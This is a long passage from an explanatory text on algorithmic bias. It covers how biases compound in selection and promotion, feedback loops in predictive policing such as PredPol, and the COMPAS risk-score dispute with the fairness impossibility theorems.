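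The answers participants gave before seeing the network's also shifted. They called 50.72 per cent of arrays more sad in the first block of trials with the network and 61.44 per cent in the last. When the researchers replaced the network with other people at each stage, the bias did not grow. Participants who had studied the first group's answers called 54.8 per cent of arrays more sad, not reliably more than the first group had. Those who then saw this second group's answers hardly changed their own.

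Part of the difference came from the network's stronger bias and part from what participants believed about the network. When the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from a person, the share of "more sad" answers reached only 55.28 per cent in the last block. When they presented human answers as those of an AI, the share reached 54.6 per cent.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One program they worked with overstated the figure by about 25 points. With this program, their own estimates went from an average of 0.62 points too high to 2.66, an increase of about a twelfth of the program's bias. With an accurate program, their average error fell from 15.03 to 13.48 points. They believed the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally strong.

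The researchers also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they prompted it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Participants had to choose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32.36 per cent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.20 per cent of the time afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

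The experiments showed that a bias can grow when a model learns it from people, and that people who started without the bias can pick up some of it from the model. They were short and used online volunteers, and nobody knows how long the effects last. The researchers also did not retrain the network on the answers of the people it had influenced, so they did not test a complete feedback loop.

### Strict cutoffs

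A slight bias in scores also matters more when few people are selected. Suppose that men's and women's scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, and that bias lowers every woman's score by 0.1 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the penalty would be 1.5 points.

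| Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 1.20 |
| 1% | 0.76% | 1.31 |
| 0.1% | 0.071% | 1.41 |

The penalty is the same in every row, but the ratio rises because the bell curve falls away proportionally faster further from the average. The same penalty therefore excludes a larger share of the women who would otherwise pass when the cutoff is far above the average than when it is near it. A company that interviews half its applicants could find little wrong with its scores, while one that uses the same scores to pick the top 1 per cent passes over nearly a quarter of the women it should have chosen.

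### Repeated promotion

Careers involve many selections in a row. Suppose half the men and 46 per cent of the women pass each round, and everyone gets a fresh rating with the same slight bias each time. One man in 256 then passes all eight rounds, compared with about one woman in 500. The ratio of men's to women's pass rates is about 1.09 in each round, and it compounds to about 1.9 over eight rounds.

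This calculation assumes the rounds are independent. If each person keeps one rating throughout, the eight rounds amount to a single strict cutoff, and the ratio is only about 1.35. Real promotions are somewhere in between, since a manager's new rating of someone is usually similar but not identical to the last one.

Martell, Lane and Emrich simulated promotion in an imaginary company with eight levels in *Male-Female Differences* (1996). The only difference between the sexes was a small bias in performance ratings. According to a summary by the University of Rhode Island, the bias at first explained only 1 per cent of the variation, yet after many rounds men held 65 per cent of the top posts.

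A bias that explains 1 per cent of the variation is larger than it sounds. With equal numbers of men and women, a gap of d standard deviations between their average ratings explains this share:

share of variation = d² / (d² + 4)

A share of 1 per cent therefore means a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations, twice the penalty in the table above. If half the men pass each of eight rounds, that gap would leave women with about 35 per cent of the places when each person keeps the same rating throughout, much as in the simulation, but only about 20 per cent when everyone is rated afresh each round.

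Later simulations replaced the general bias with particular kinds of unfair treatment. In *Insidious Nonetheless*, Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021) gave simulated employees projects that succeeded or failed at random, so that men and women did equally well. Employees gained credit for successes and lost it for failures. When 15 per cent of the staff at each level left, those with the most credit were promoted. The simulation then added six biases found in earlier research on real workplaces. Women got less credit for success and more blame for failure, whether working alone or in mixed teams. They also lost credit when they complained of unfairness, and got fewer of the "stretch" projects that counted three times as much as ordinary ones. The size of the bias was set so that sex explained about 2 per cent of the variation in credit.

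Women held half the posts at every level when the simulation ran without the biases, but men dominated the upper levels when it included all six. Small, frequent biases had the largest effect. Losing a stretch project could change a woman's career, but such projects were too rare to change the balance of men and women across the company.

A small bias can have a large effect when it is repeated, because it accumulates while luck tends to even out. Suppose that a promotion depends on the total of 25 ratings, each of which is pure luck apart from a penalty of 0.1 standard deviations for women. The total penalty is 25 times as large as the penalty on one rating, but the spread due to luck is only 5 times as large (the square root of 25). The women's average total is therefore 0.5 standard deviations below the men's, and if half the men are above the cutoff, only 31 per cent of the women are.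 If people also differ in lasting ability, those differences add up as fast as the bias does, so the gap in standard deviations grows less.

In this simulation, the women who reached the top had more successes than the men at that level, because they had needed more successes to earn the same credit. A model trained on this company's promotions could learn the same double standard.

### What the simulations assume

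A simulation can show what would follow from a bias, but not whether real companies have one or whether anything counteracts it. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, rebuilt the 1996 simulation to see what its result depended on. Men's advantage built up only over decades of ordinary promotion cycles. It required a constant gap between men's and women's average ratings, an equal spread of ratings in both groups, and staff who left at random and at a low rate. The advantage shrank when more people left, or when leaving depended more on how well people did their jobs.

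Company structure matters too. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) compared a company of 27,531 managers on seven levels with one of 757 on five. Women generally did better in the upper levels of the smaller company, where they had to win fewer competitions to get there. Even a bias explaining 5 per cent of the variation left women with more than the 17 per cent of upper posts that the simulation aimed to reach, so biased ratings alone did not produce a large enough gap. Dividing jobs into "line" jobs, which run the main business, and "staff" jobs, which support it, cut women's share of chief executive posts to 25–30 per cent without any bias in ratings.

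Meldgin and colleagues also found that a difference in spread often mattered more than a difference in averages. Suppose men and women have the same average rating, but men's ratings are spread 10 per cent more widely. Equal shares of men and women pass a cutoff in the middle. When the cutoff is high enough that only 1 per cent of women pass, 1.7 per cent of men do, a larger advantage than the 1.31 in the table of cutoffs. They conclude that developing talent and recognising high performers might help women more than programs to reduce bias in ratings. This is plausible for a company like the simulated one, but the raters may cause the difference in spread, for example by reserving the highest marks for men.

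The simulation's timescale is less reassuring for software, because a program that rescores the same people every month could go through as many rounds in a few years, while a company that promotes people once a year needs decades.

In *Bias in context* (2022), Hardy, Tey and colleagues, including Martell, studied hiring rather than promotion. They estimated how bias in evaluations would affect who gets hired across a wide range of scenarios, including some with measures to increase diversity, and concluded that "small biases in hiring evaluations have big consequences".

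### Do small biases cancel out?

Psychologists have had much the same dispute over the Implicit Association Test. For tests of Black–white attitudes, a 2009 review by Greenwald and colleagues found an average correlation with behaviour of 0.236, while a rival review by Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues found 0.148. In *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) attribute most of the difference to the teams' rules for choosing which results to include. They argue that effects of this size can still have large consequences for society. The rival team replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that the test predicts discrimination poorly whichever figure is used, and called the significance for society "unknown".

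Squaring the two correlations gives 5.6 and 2.2 per cent of the variation, both more than the 1 per cent in the 1996 simulation. But these figures can't be put into the simulation, because they describe how well a test distinguishes people who discriminate more from people who discriminate less. The simulation's input is the average difference in how men and women are rated. If everyone in an office marked women down equally, the test couldn't predict who discriminated more, but the women would still lose out.

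The sceptics are right that a small effect does not have to grow. One assessor's bias may offset another's, a second interviewer may overrule the first, or a person's work may eventually correct a poor first rating. People also sometimes correct themselves. In the face experiment, the first group answered "more sad" in 56.72 per cent of trials in their first block, but only 51.87 per cent in the later ones.

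Whether biases cancel out therefore depends on their direction, which researchers can check. In the British experiment with paired CVs, there were six posts for which employers shortlisted only one of the two candidates, and each time it was the one with the English name. If employers had been equally likely to favour either name, the chance of this result would have been 1 in 64. Six posts are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result gives no sign that the biases cancelled out.

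A small bias grows through repeated selection only if most of the decisions lean the same way and losing one round hurts a person's chances in the next. It grows more if the ratings reflect a lot of luck and little evidence of ability, and if nobody later compares them with how people performed. Using the same software everywhere makes it much more likely that most decisions will lean the same way.

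### Ten employers, one model

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is 0.2 to the power of ten, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model with the same inputs and threshold, they all reject the same 20 per cent of suitable applicants.

The average suitable applicant gets two wrongful rejections out of ten, whether the employers make independent errors or all use the same model. When the errors are independent, nearly everyone who is wrongly turned down by one employer can get through at another. When all the employers use one model, four-fifths of suitable applicants are never wrongly rejected, and the other fifth are rejected everywhere. The medical applicants whom St George's wrongly rejected could at least try other schools, whose selectors had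 their own prejudices but did not use Franglen's program.

Sharing a model has a large effect even when only some employers do it. If six of the ten employers use one model and the other four decide independently, all ten reject about one suitable applicant in 3,000. That is more than 3,000 times the rate when all ten decide independently.

Using different models may not help much if they have the same weaknesses. Suppose each employer has its own model, but all the models are bad at assessing the same tenth of suitable applicants, perhaps because their careers look unusual. Each model rejects 90 per cent of this group and about 12 per cent of the other suitable applicants, so its overall error rate is still 20 per cent. About 3.5 per cent of all suitable applicants are then rejected by all ten employers, nearly all of them from this group.

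Models that learn from the same data can easily share a weakness. In the face experiment, networks of different designs developed a similar bias when Glickman and Sharot trained them on the same people's answers. Developers working separately can also introduce the same fault by choosing the same label to predict. If several health risk tools all predict cost, for example, a sick patient with low past costs may get too low a risk score from all of them.

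One advantage of a shared model is that its maker can correct it for everyone at once. The company behind the hospital risk score could test a new label on millions of patients, whereas ten employers with different prejudices would each need a separate correction. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and no employer in this example could do so by counting its own mistakes, because each would find that it had wrongly rejected 20 per cent of suitable applicants whether or not the other nine had rejected the same people.

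## Predictive policing: when a system's output becomes its next data

Glickman and Sharot's experiment did not include a complete feedback loop, in which a system's output shapes its later training data. Police forces that use prediction software can create one. The software learns from records of past crime, officers patrol where it predicts more crime, and the crimes they find there are added to the records it learns from next.

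### Forecasting places

Some predictive policing systems forecast who will offend, and others forecast where crime will happen. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* describes the second kind as an extension of hot-spot policing, in which officers concentrate on the few areas where most crime occurs.

The best-known product, PredPol, divided a city into boxes 500 feet square. It used only the type, place and time of recorded crimes, and calculated a rate for each box:

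λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the predicted crime rate at time t, and μ is the box's long-run background rate. The sum covers earlier crimes recorded in the box, at times tᵢ. Each one raises the predicted rate by θω, and the effect then fades at a speed set by ω. The formula comes from the study of earthquakes and aftershocks. It is applied to crime on the theory that burglars, for example, often return to the same area. Over time, each recorded crime adds θ crimes to the forecast. If θ were 0.2, five recorded burglaries would lead the software to predict one more. In the large American jurisdiction that Jabri (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Policing*, the patrol map for each shift showed the 24 boxes with the highest predicted rates in each district.

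The formula does not distinguish between a crime that a victim reported and one that a patrol happened to see. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), around 80 per cent of crime reports come from victims and witnesses and about 6 per cent from police on the scene. But drug possession has no victim to call the police, so it mostly enters the records when an officer finds it, and officers can find it only where they go.

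Suppose two areas have equal crime, but police have recorded 51 crimes in one and 49 in the other. Software predicts more crime in the area with more records, so patrols go there every day and record 10 more crimes. After 30 days the totals are 351 and 49. The initial difference of two could easily have been chance, but one area now seems to have about seven times as much crime as the other. The forecast also seems to come true every day, because patrols record crime only in the area the software picked.

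### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what PredPol's published formula would do with police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Nobody has a complete list of drug crimes, so they estimated drug use by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland and varied mainly with the number of people living in each place. But two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

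The researchers then ran the formula for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each part of the city. Black people would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups. The formula was only reproducing the pattern in the existing records, so this result did not involve a feedback loop.

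To simulate the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would observe 20 per cent more crime wherever the formula sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The predicted gap between targeted places and the rest grew wider than it had without the extra crimes. The researchers chose the 20 per cent figure themselves, so the simulation shows how a loop could work but not how strong it would be in a real police force. National survey data may also describe Oakland imperfectly, though such errors seem unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

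### Balls in an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out mathematically when such a loop gets out of control. In its model, one officer visits area A or area B each day. An urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each one in B. The officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The chance of visiting an area therefore equals its share of the recorded crimes, which is a milder rule than always going to the area with more.

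The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. This is easier in the model than it would be in practice, because officers in the model find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

When the true rates are equal, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on chance and on the starting records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. If it starts with 51 red and 49 black, there is a two-in-three chance that the final share of red will be within about five points of 51 per cent. If it starts with 80 red and 20 black, the average final share of red is 80 per cent. So patrols don't all end up in one area, but a bias in the old records persists, because the officer gathers new evidence in the same proportions as the old.

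Now suppose an officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. A fair division would give B 52.4 per cent of the patrols (11/21). If B's current share of the records is p, its expected share of new records is:

0.11p / (0.11p + 0.10(1 − p))

This is always more than p, unless one area already has all the records. It is 52.4 per cent when p is 50 per cent, 54.8 when p is 52.4, and 90.8 when p is 90. The share therefore rises past the fair value, and in the long run all patrols go to B.

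If both areas start with 50 records and no record ever expires, B will usually need more than a hundred billion records to reach a 90 per cent share. B's share grows much faster when the areas' crime rates differ more and old records drop out. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each record a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after each round. The higher-crime neighbourhood should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but its share approached 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days.

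Residents' crime reports reduce the problem, because they don't depend on where police patrol. If these reports and the crimes police discover count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier neighbourhood about 60 per cent of patrols. That is close to the correct share, but the calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the same rate.

The researchers' correction discards more of the discoveries from places that officers visit more. If A gets 90 per cent of the visits, the software ignores 90 per cent of the crimes that officers discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. Suppose each visit to either area has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime. In 1,000 visits, officers would find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The software would keep about 9 from each, which correctly shows that the areas are equal. Reported crimes need no such discount.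 The correction changes only the data going in, so a police force could apply it without access to the software's code. When Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol's formula in a simulation, the forecasts were still noisy but stayed around the correct ratio instead of drifting away from it.

The correction works only if officers sometimes visit both areas. In the example that ended with 351 and 49 records, officers never went to the second area, so there were no discoveries there to compare. A force that always patrols the boxes with the highest scores would have to send some patrols elsewhere to learn what it was missing. The correction also can't help if officers stop and search people more readily in one area, because it adjusts for the number of visits and not for what officers do during them.

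### The Los Angeles trial

PredPol's makers replied that the Oakland study did not describe their product. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes the company as saying it did not predict drug crimes because they "can be selectively enforced". The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac did not use predictions that PredPol had issued to police.

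A field trial in Los Angeles provides more direct evidence. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time, based on forecasts of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. PredPol's formula chose the boxes on some randomly selected days and a police analyst chose them on the others, and the officers did not know which.

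The racial make-up of arrests across the divisions did not differ significantly between days when the formula was used and days when it was not (p = 0.70). Within the boxes, arrests were much more common on formula days, but so was reported crime.

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in formula's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
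| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The trial is good evidence that using the formula instead of the analysts did not greatly change who was arrested across these divisions. But only about 3 per cent of arrests on the analysts' days and 6 per cent on the formula's days took place in the boxes, so a change there would barely affect the overall figures. In Southwest, Black people made up 70 per cent of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 76 per cent in the formula's. The racial differences in the boxes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40 across the three divisions), but there were too few arrests there to rule out a moderate effect.

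Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't show whether the arrests were biased. If the analysts' choices led to biased arrests, a formula that led to equally biased arrests would still pass their test. The trial also switched between methods from day to day, so any effect of one day's patrols on later records could influence both methods, and the trial could not test for a long-term feedback loop. Some of the researchers had ties to PredPol.

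Jabri's later study used a change the police force made in November 2019, when it added home and business burglaries to the crimes behind its forecasts. This changed the boxes on officers' maps, but the software kept calculating the old boxes without showing them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare places with similar predicted risk, with and without the extra patrols. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes. But they also widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests over traffic incidents and in arrests for serious violence, where the gap grew because fewer white people were arrested.

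These results suggest that the loop can either correct or reinforce itself. If patrols deter burglars, fewer victims call the police, the forecast falls and the patrols move elsewhere. If patrols uncover more traffic offences and the software counts them, the forecast rises and the patrols return. Lum and Isaac's simulation assumed that patrols increase recorded crime, which is more plausible for drug possession than for burglary.

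### Relying on victims

*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, a 2020 paper on a trial in Pittsburgh, advises against using arrests or drug offences as inputs. The Pittsburgh system used selected offence reports and emergency calls. The paper reports that serious violent crime fell by 34 per cent in temporary hot spots and 24 per cent in long-standing ones, and that police made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. The system's designers still warned that emergency calls could be biased.

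Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested how much differences in crime reporting could affect predictions. They used a survey from Bogotá, Colombia, where the share of victims who reported crimes to the police ranged from 13 to 33 per cent across districts. They simulated six years of crime, kept only the reported crimes, and trained a model much like PredPol's on them. Each day the model picked the 50 one-kilometre-wide squares with the highest predicted crime.

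In Usaquén, where only 13 per cent of victims reported crimes, the model predicted about a fifth as many hot spots as there were. In Kennedy, where 28 per cent reported them, it predicted 26 per cent too many. Usaquén also had the highest share of residents who had been victims of crime, so the bias took patrols away from people who needed them. This bias arose even though officers' behaviour did not affect the data, so leaving out arrests can remove one source of bias and still leave another.

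Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of predicted hot spots closer to the truth, but the adjusted forecasts often picked the wrong squares, because a district-wide rate doesn't show which streets the unreported crimes came from. A police force also can't safely guess which groups report less. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44 per cent of assaults where victim and attacker were both Black, compared with 25–33 per cent for other racial pairings.

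A simulation of Baltimore suggests that ordinary hot-spot mapping, the older method, has similar problems. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's formula with two versions of hot-spot mapping over 300 days, in eight settings. PredPol's formula was the most accurate on average in seven settings, and had the smallest gap in police share between Black and white neighbourhoods in five. The researchers conclude that the formula's bias grew faster, so it could do worse over a longer period. In some settings the bias sent more police to white neighbourhoods. Because the simulation treated police records as the true pattern of crime, it could not detect any bias already in them.

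People can create the same loop without software. In a preliminary draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) asked 182 Colombian police captains which of two invented neighbourhoods had more crime. The captains could see the number of reports and the share of crimes that residents reported. For example, 120 reports at a rate of 75 per cent imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at 50 per cent imply 200. The captains were right 77 per cent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41 per cent when it did not. When their choices affected later reporting rates, 37 per cent fell into a self-reinforcing pattern of overestimating crime in one place. Software that adjusted for reporting rates did not improve the average result, because the captains who most needed its advice overrode it.

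### What became of the products

PredPol had customers in almost sixty American cities in 2015 and around 38 in 2021. Its maker later renamed itself Geolitica. The digital-rights group EFF reported that SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, was buying Geolitica and had already acquired PredPol's main rival, HunchLab, in 2018. SoundThinking now offers police a patrol tool called ResourceRouter as part of its *SafetySmart Platform for Law Enforcement*.

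The British government announced plans in January 2026 to spend £115 million on AI for all 43 police forces in England and Wales, according to Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*. The money covers many uses besides prediction. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the civil-liberties group Liberty says police already use software to predict where and when crime will happen. It wants binding rules on the data this software uses, independent testing and a regulator to enforce them.

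Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned predictions, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not generally cover forecasts of where crime will occur. In the United States, Techdirt's *predictive policing* relays a September 2026 report by 404 Media that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial records and other data to choose drivers for local police to stop. The drivers are not suspected of any specific crime.

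## COMPAS: one risk score, two definitions of fairness

American courts use software to forecast what individuals will do. The most disputed example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe. In 2016 journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as risky about twice as often as white defendants. Its defenders showed that Black and white defendants with the same score had about the same chance of rearrest. Both findings were correct, and researchers soon proved that almost any realistic score would produce this conflict.

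COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10 on several scales, including the risk of any new offence and the risk of a violent one. It uses more than 100 factors, such as age, sex and criminal history (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*). Race is not an input, and the formula is a trade secret. Courts use COMPAS before trial and at sentencing, according to the University of Oxford's *United States of America*, an overview of AI in the justice system. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) examines four years of its use at a New Mexico jail.

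### What the journalists counted

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that such software was biased against Black people. ProPublica described the method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in 3.75 per cent of a sample of 400.

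ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. It treated every score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
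| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score had not flagged. Precision is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, so it is 100 per cent minus the false discovery rate.

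Differences in age and criminal record explain only part of the gap in false positives. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge. When ProPublica applied a stricter cutoff, counting only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were still three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly flagged.

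### The case for the score

Northpointe replied that precision was about the same for both races. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by the independent critics Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, made a similar case in more detail. It did not endorse COMPAS or the use of risk scores in sentencing, though Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts' administrative office, which had developed its own risk tool. The paper compared rearrest rates within each of the three risk bands. In the low band, 29 per cent of white and 35 per cent of Black defendants were rearrested. The figures were 53 and 56 per cent in the medium band, and 73 and 75 per cent in the high band. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that at a score of exactly 7, the rearrest rate was 60 per cent for white and 61 per cent for Black defendants.

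This is calibration, and there is a strong argument for it. A judge needs a 7 to mean the same thing whoever the defendant is. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that otherwise the judge would have a reason to treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently. Professional standards for educational and psychological tests define bias in much the same way. Flores and colleagues also object that ProPublica turned COMPAS's probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. If ten people each have a 60 per cent chance of a new arrest, about four will not have one, which does not show that the score was wrong.

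They also complain that Northpointe designed the recidivism scales for people already on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That seems a better criticism of Broward County than of ProPublica, since the county was the one using the scales before trial.

The critics' test still reveals a bias in COMPAS, which overstated women's risk compared with men's. Among people rated high risk, 61.2 per cent of men but only 47.5 per cent of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

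Calibration can also hide deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine that 20 per cent of Black defendants and 20 per cent of white defendants reoffend, and that a court detains anyone whose risk score is above 30 per cent. The score's designer uses all the available information to give Black defendants scores of 10, 20 or 40 per cent, but ignores it for white defendants and gives them all 20 per cent. Every score is accurate on average and the cutoff is the same for everyone, but the court detains the riskiest Black defendants and no white defendants. There is no evidence that Northpointe did this, but a calibration test could not have detected it.

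### Why both findings can be true

ProPublica compared false positive rates, while Northpointe compared precision. A short calculation connects the two.

Let p be the base rate, PPV the precision and FNR the false negative rate. Among N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. If the precision is PPV, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying gives the number of false flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

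FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A risk score could have a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If 500 people in the first group reoffend, the score flags 325 of them and about 217 of the 500 who don't, which is a false positive rate of 43 per cent. If 400 people in the second group reoffend, it flags 260 of them and about 173 of the 600 who don't, which is a false positive rate of 29 per cent. Although the score is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, people who don't reoffend are about 50 per cent more likely to be flagged if they are in the first group.

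The formula also shows how much of the gap in Broward County came from the base rates. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and this figure is the product of three ratios:

1.91 = 1.63 × 0.85 × 1.38

The difference in base rates accounts for the factor of 1.63. Precision was slightly higher for Black defendants, which multiplied the gap by 0.85. The last factor arises because the score flagged 72 per cent of Black reoffenders but only 52 per cent of white ones. The unequal base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable for a score with similar precision in both groups, but they did not force a gap of exactly this size.

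### The theorems

Chouldechova concluded that, in general, if a tool has the same precision in two groups at a given cutoff but the base rates differ, its false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal. The formula allows one useful exception, a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Such a tool has a precision of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, and it can miss the same share of reoffenders in each.

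Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any cutoff. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, of the people who get a score of, say, 0.3, 30 per cent reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

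A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same base rate.

The reason takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate p, so:

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x

If y is below 1, this rearranges to:

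p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must be the same too. If y equals 1, then x has to be 0. The prediction is then perfect, because everyone who will reoffend scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if it comes close to one of the two exceptions. The theorem holds however the score is produced, so it applies equally to a judge who estimates risks without a computer. It doesn't establish which condition to give up.

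### Which inequality to accept

Chouldechova lists three options for a designer when base rates differ. The first is to keep precision and false positive rates equal and let false negative rates differ, which in Broward County would have meant missing about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 per cent. The second is to keep precision and false negative rates equal and let false positive rates differ. The third is to let precision differ so that both error rates match, for example by setting a higher cutoff for Black defendants. Chouldechova thinks the third option may be best in some cases, and shows that allowing even a small difference in precision gives a designer a much wider choice of error rates.

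The choice of fairness measure should depend on what a flag leads to. If each flag added 30 days in jail, a gap of 21 percentage points in false positive rates would mean that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend spent an average of about 6 days longer in jail than white defendants who did not. If a flag led only to an offer of drug treatment or housing, the people the score missed might have more reason to complain. Amsterdam later had to make this choice for a welfare check, where a flag meant an investigation.

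Corbett-Davies and colleagues object that separate cutoffs hold people to different standards depending on their race. They tried to estimate the downsides of separate cutoffs in Broward County, using their own model of the risk of violent crime. With a single cutoff that detained 30 per cent of defendants overall, the court would detain 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among those with no later arrest for violence, it would detain 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white defendants.

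They then chose separate cutoffs that equalised these false positive rates while still detaining 30 per cent of defendants. This meant releasing some higher-risk defendants and detaining lower-risk ones in their place. These lower-risk defendants made up 14 per cent of all detainees. They estimated that violent crime by released defendants would rise by 7 per cent, or by 9 per cent under cutoffs that detained equal shares of each race. These are predictions from the arrest records of 3,377 people, not results from a court that tried the policy.

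### Rearrest as a label

Everyone in this dispute used arrests to measure reoffending. An arrest depends on what the police do as well as what the person does, so arrests may be as misleading a measure of crime as cost was of illness in the hospital score.

Suppose that half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 80 per cent of the reoffenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other. The rearrest rates are then 40 and 30 per cent. A score that predicts rearrest accurately will rate the more heavily policed group as riskier and will pass the calibration test, because that test uses the same arrests. ProPublica's measure is also distorted, because some of its "false positives" are people who reoffended without getting caught, and there would be more such people in the group that police watch less.

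Many offenders do avoid arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. This biases the comparison if the chance of getting caught differs by race, and the evidence that it does is strongest for drugs. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites estimates that Black people make up 12.5 per cent of people who use illegal drugs but account for 29 per cent of drug arrests. This fits what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland.

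The evidence on violent crime is less clear. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that Black people are arrested for it at a much higher rate than white people but convicted at a lower one. The figures they cite don't support the claim about convictions, since Black people were 39 per cent of those convicted of violent crimes but only about 13 per cent of the population. Convictions may also be biased, so we can't tell from these figures how much violent crime each group commits.

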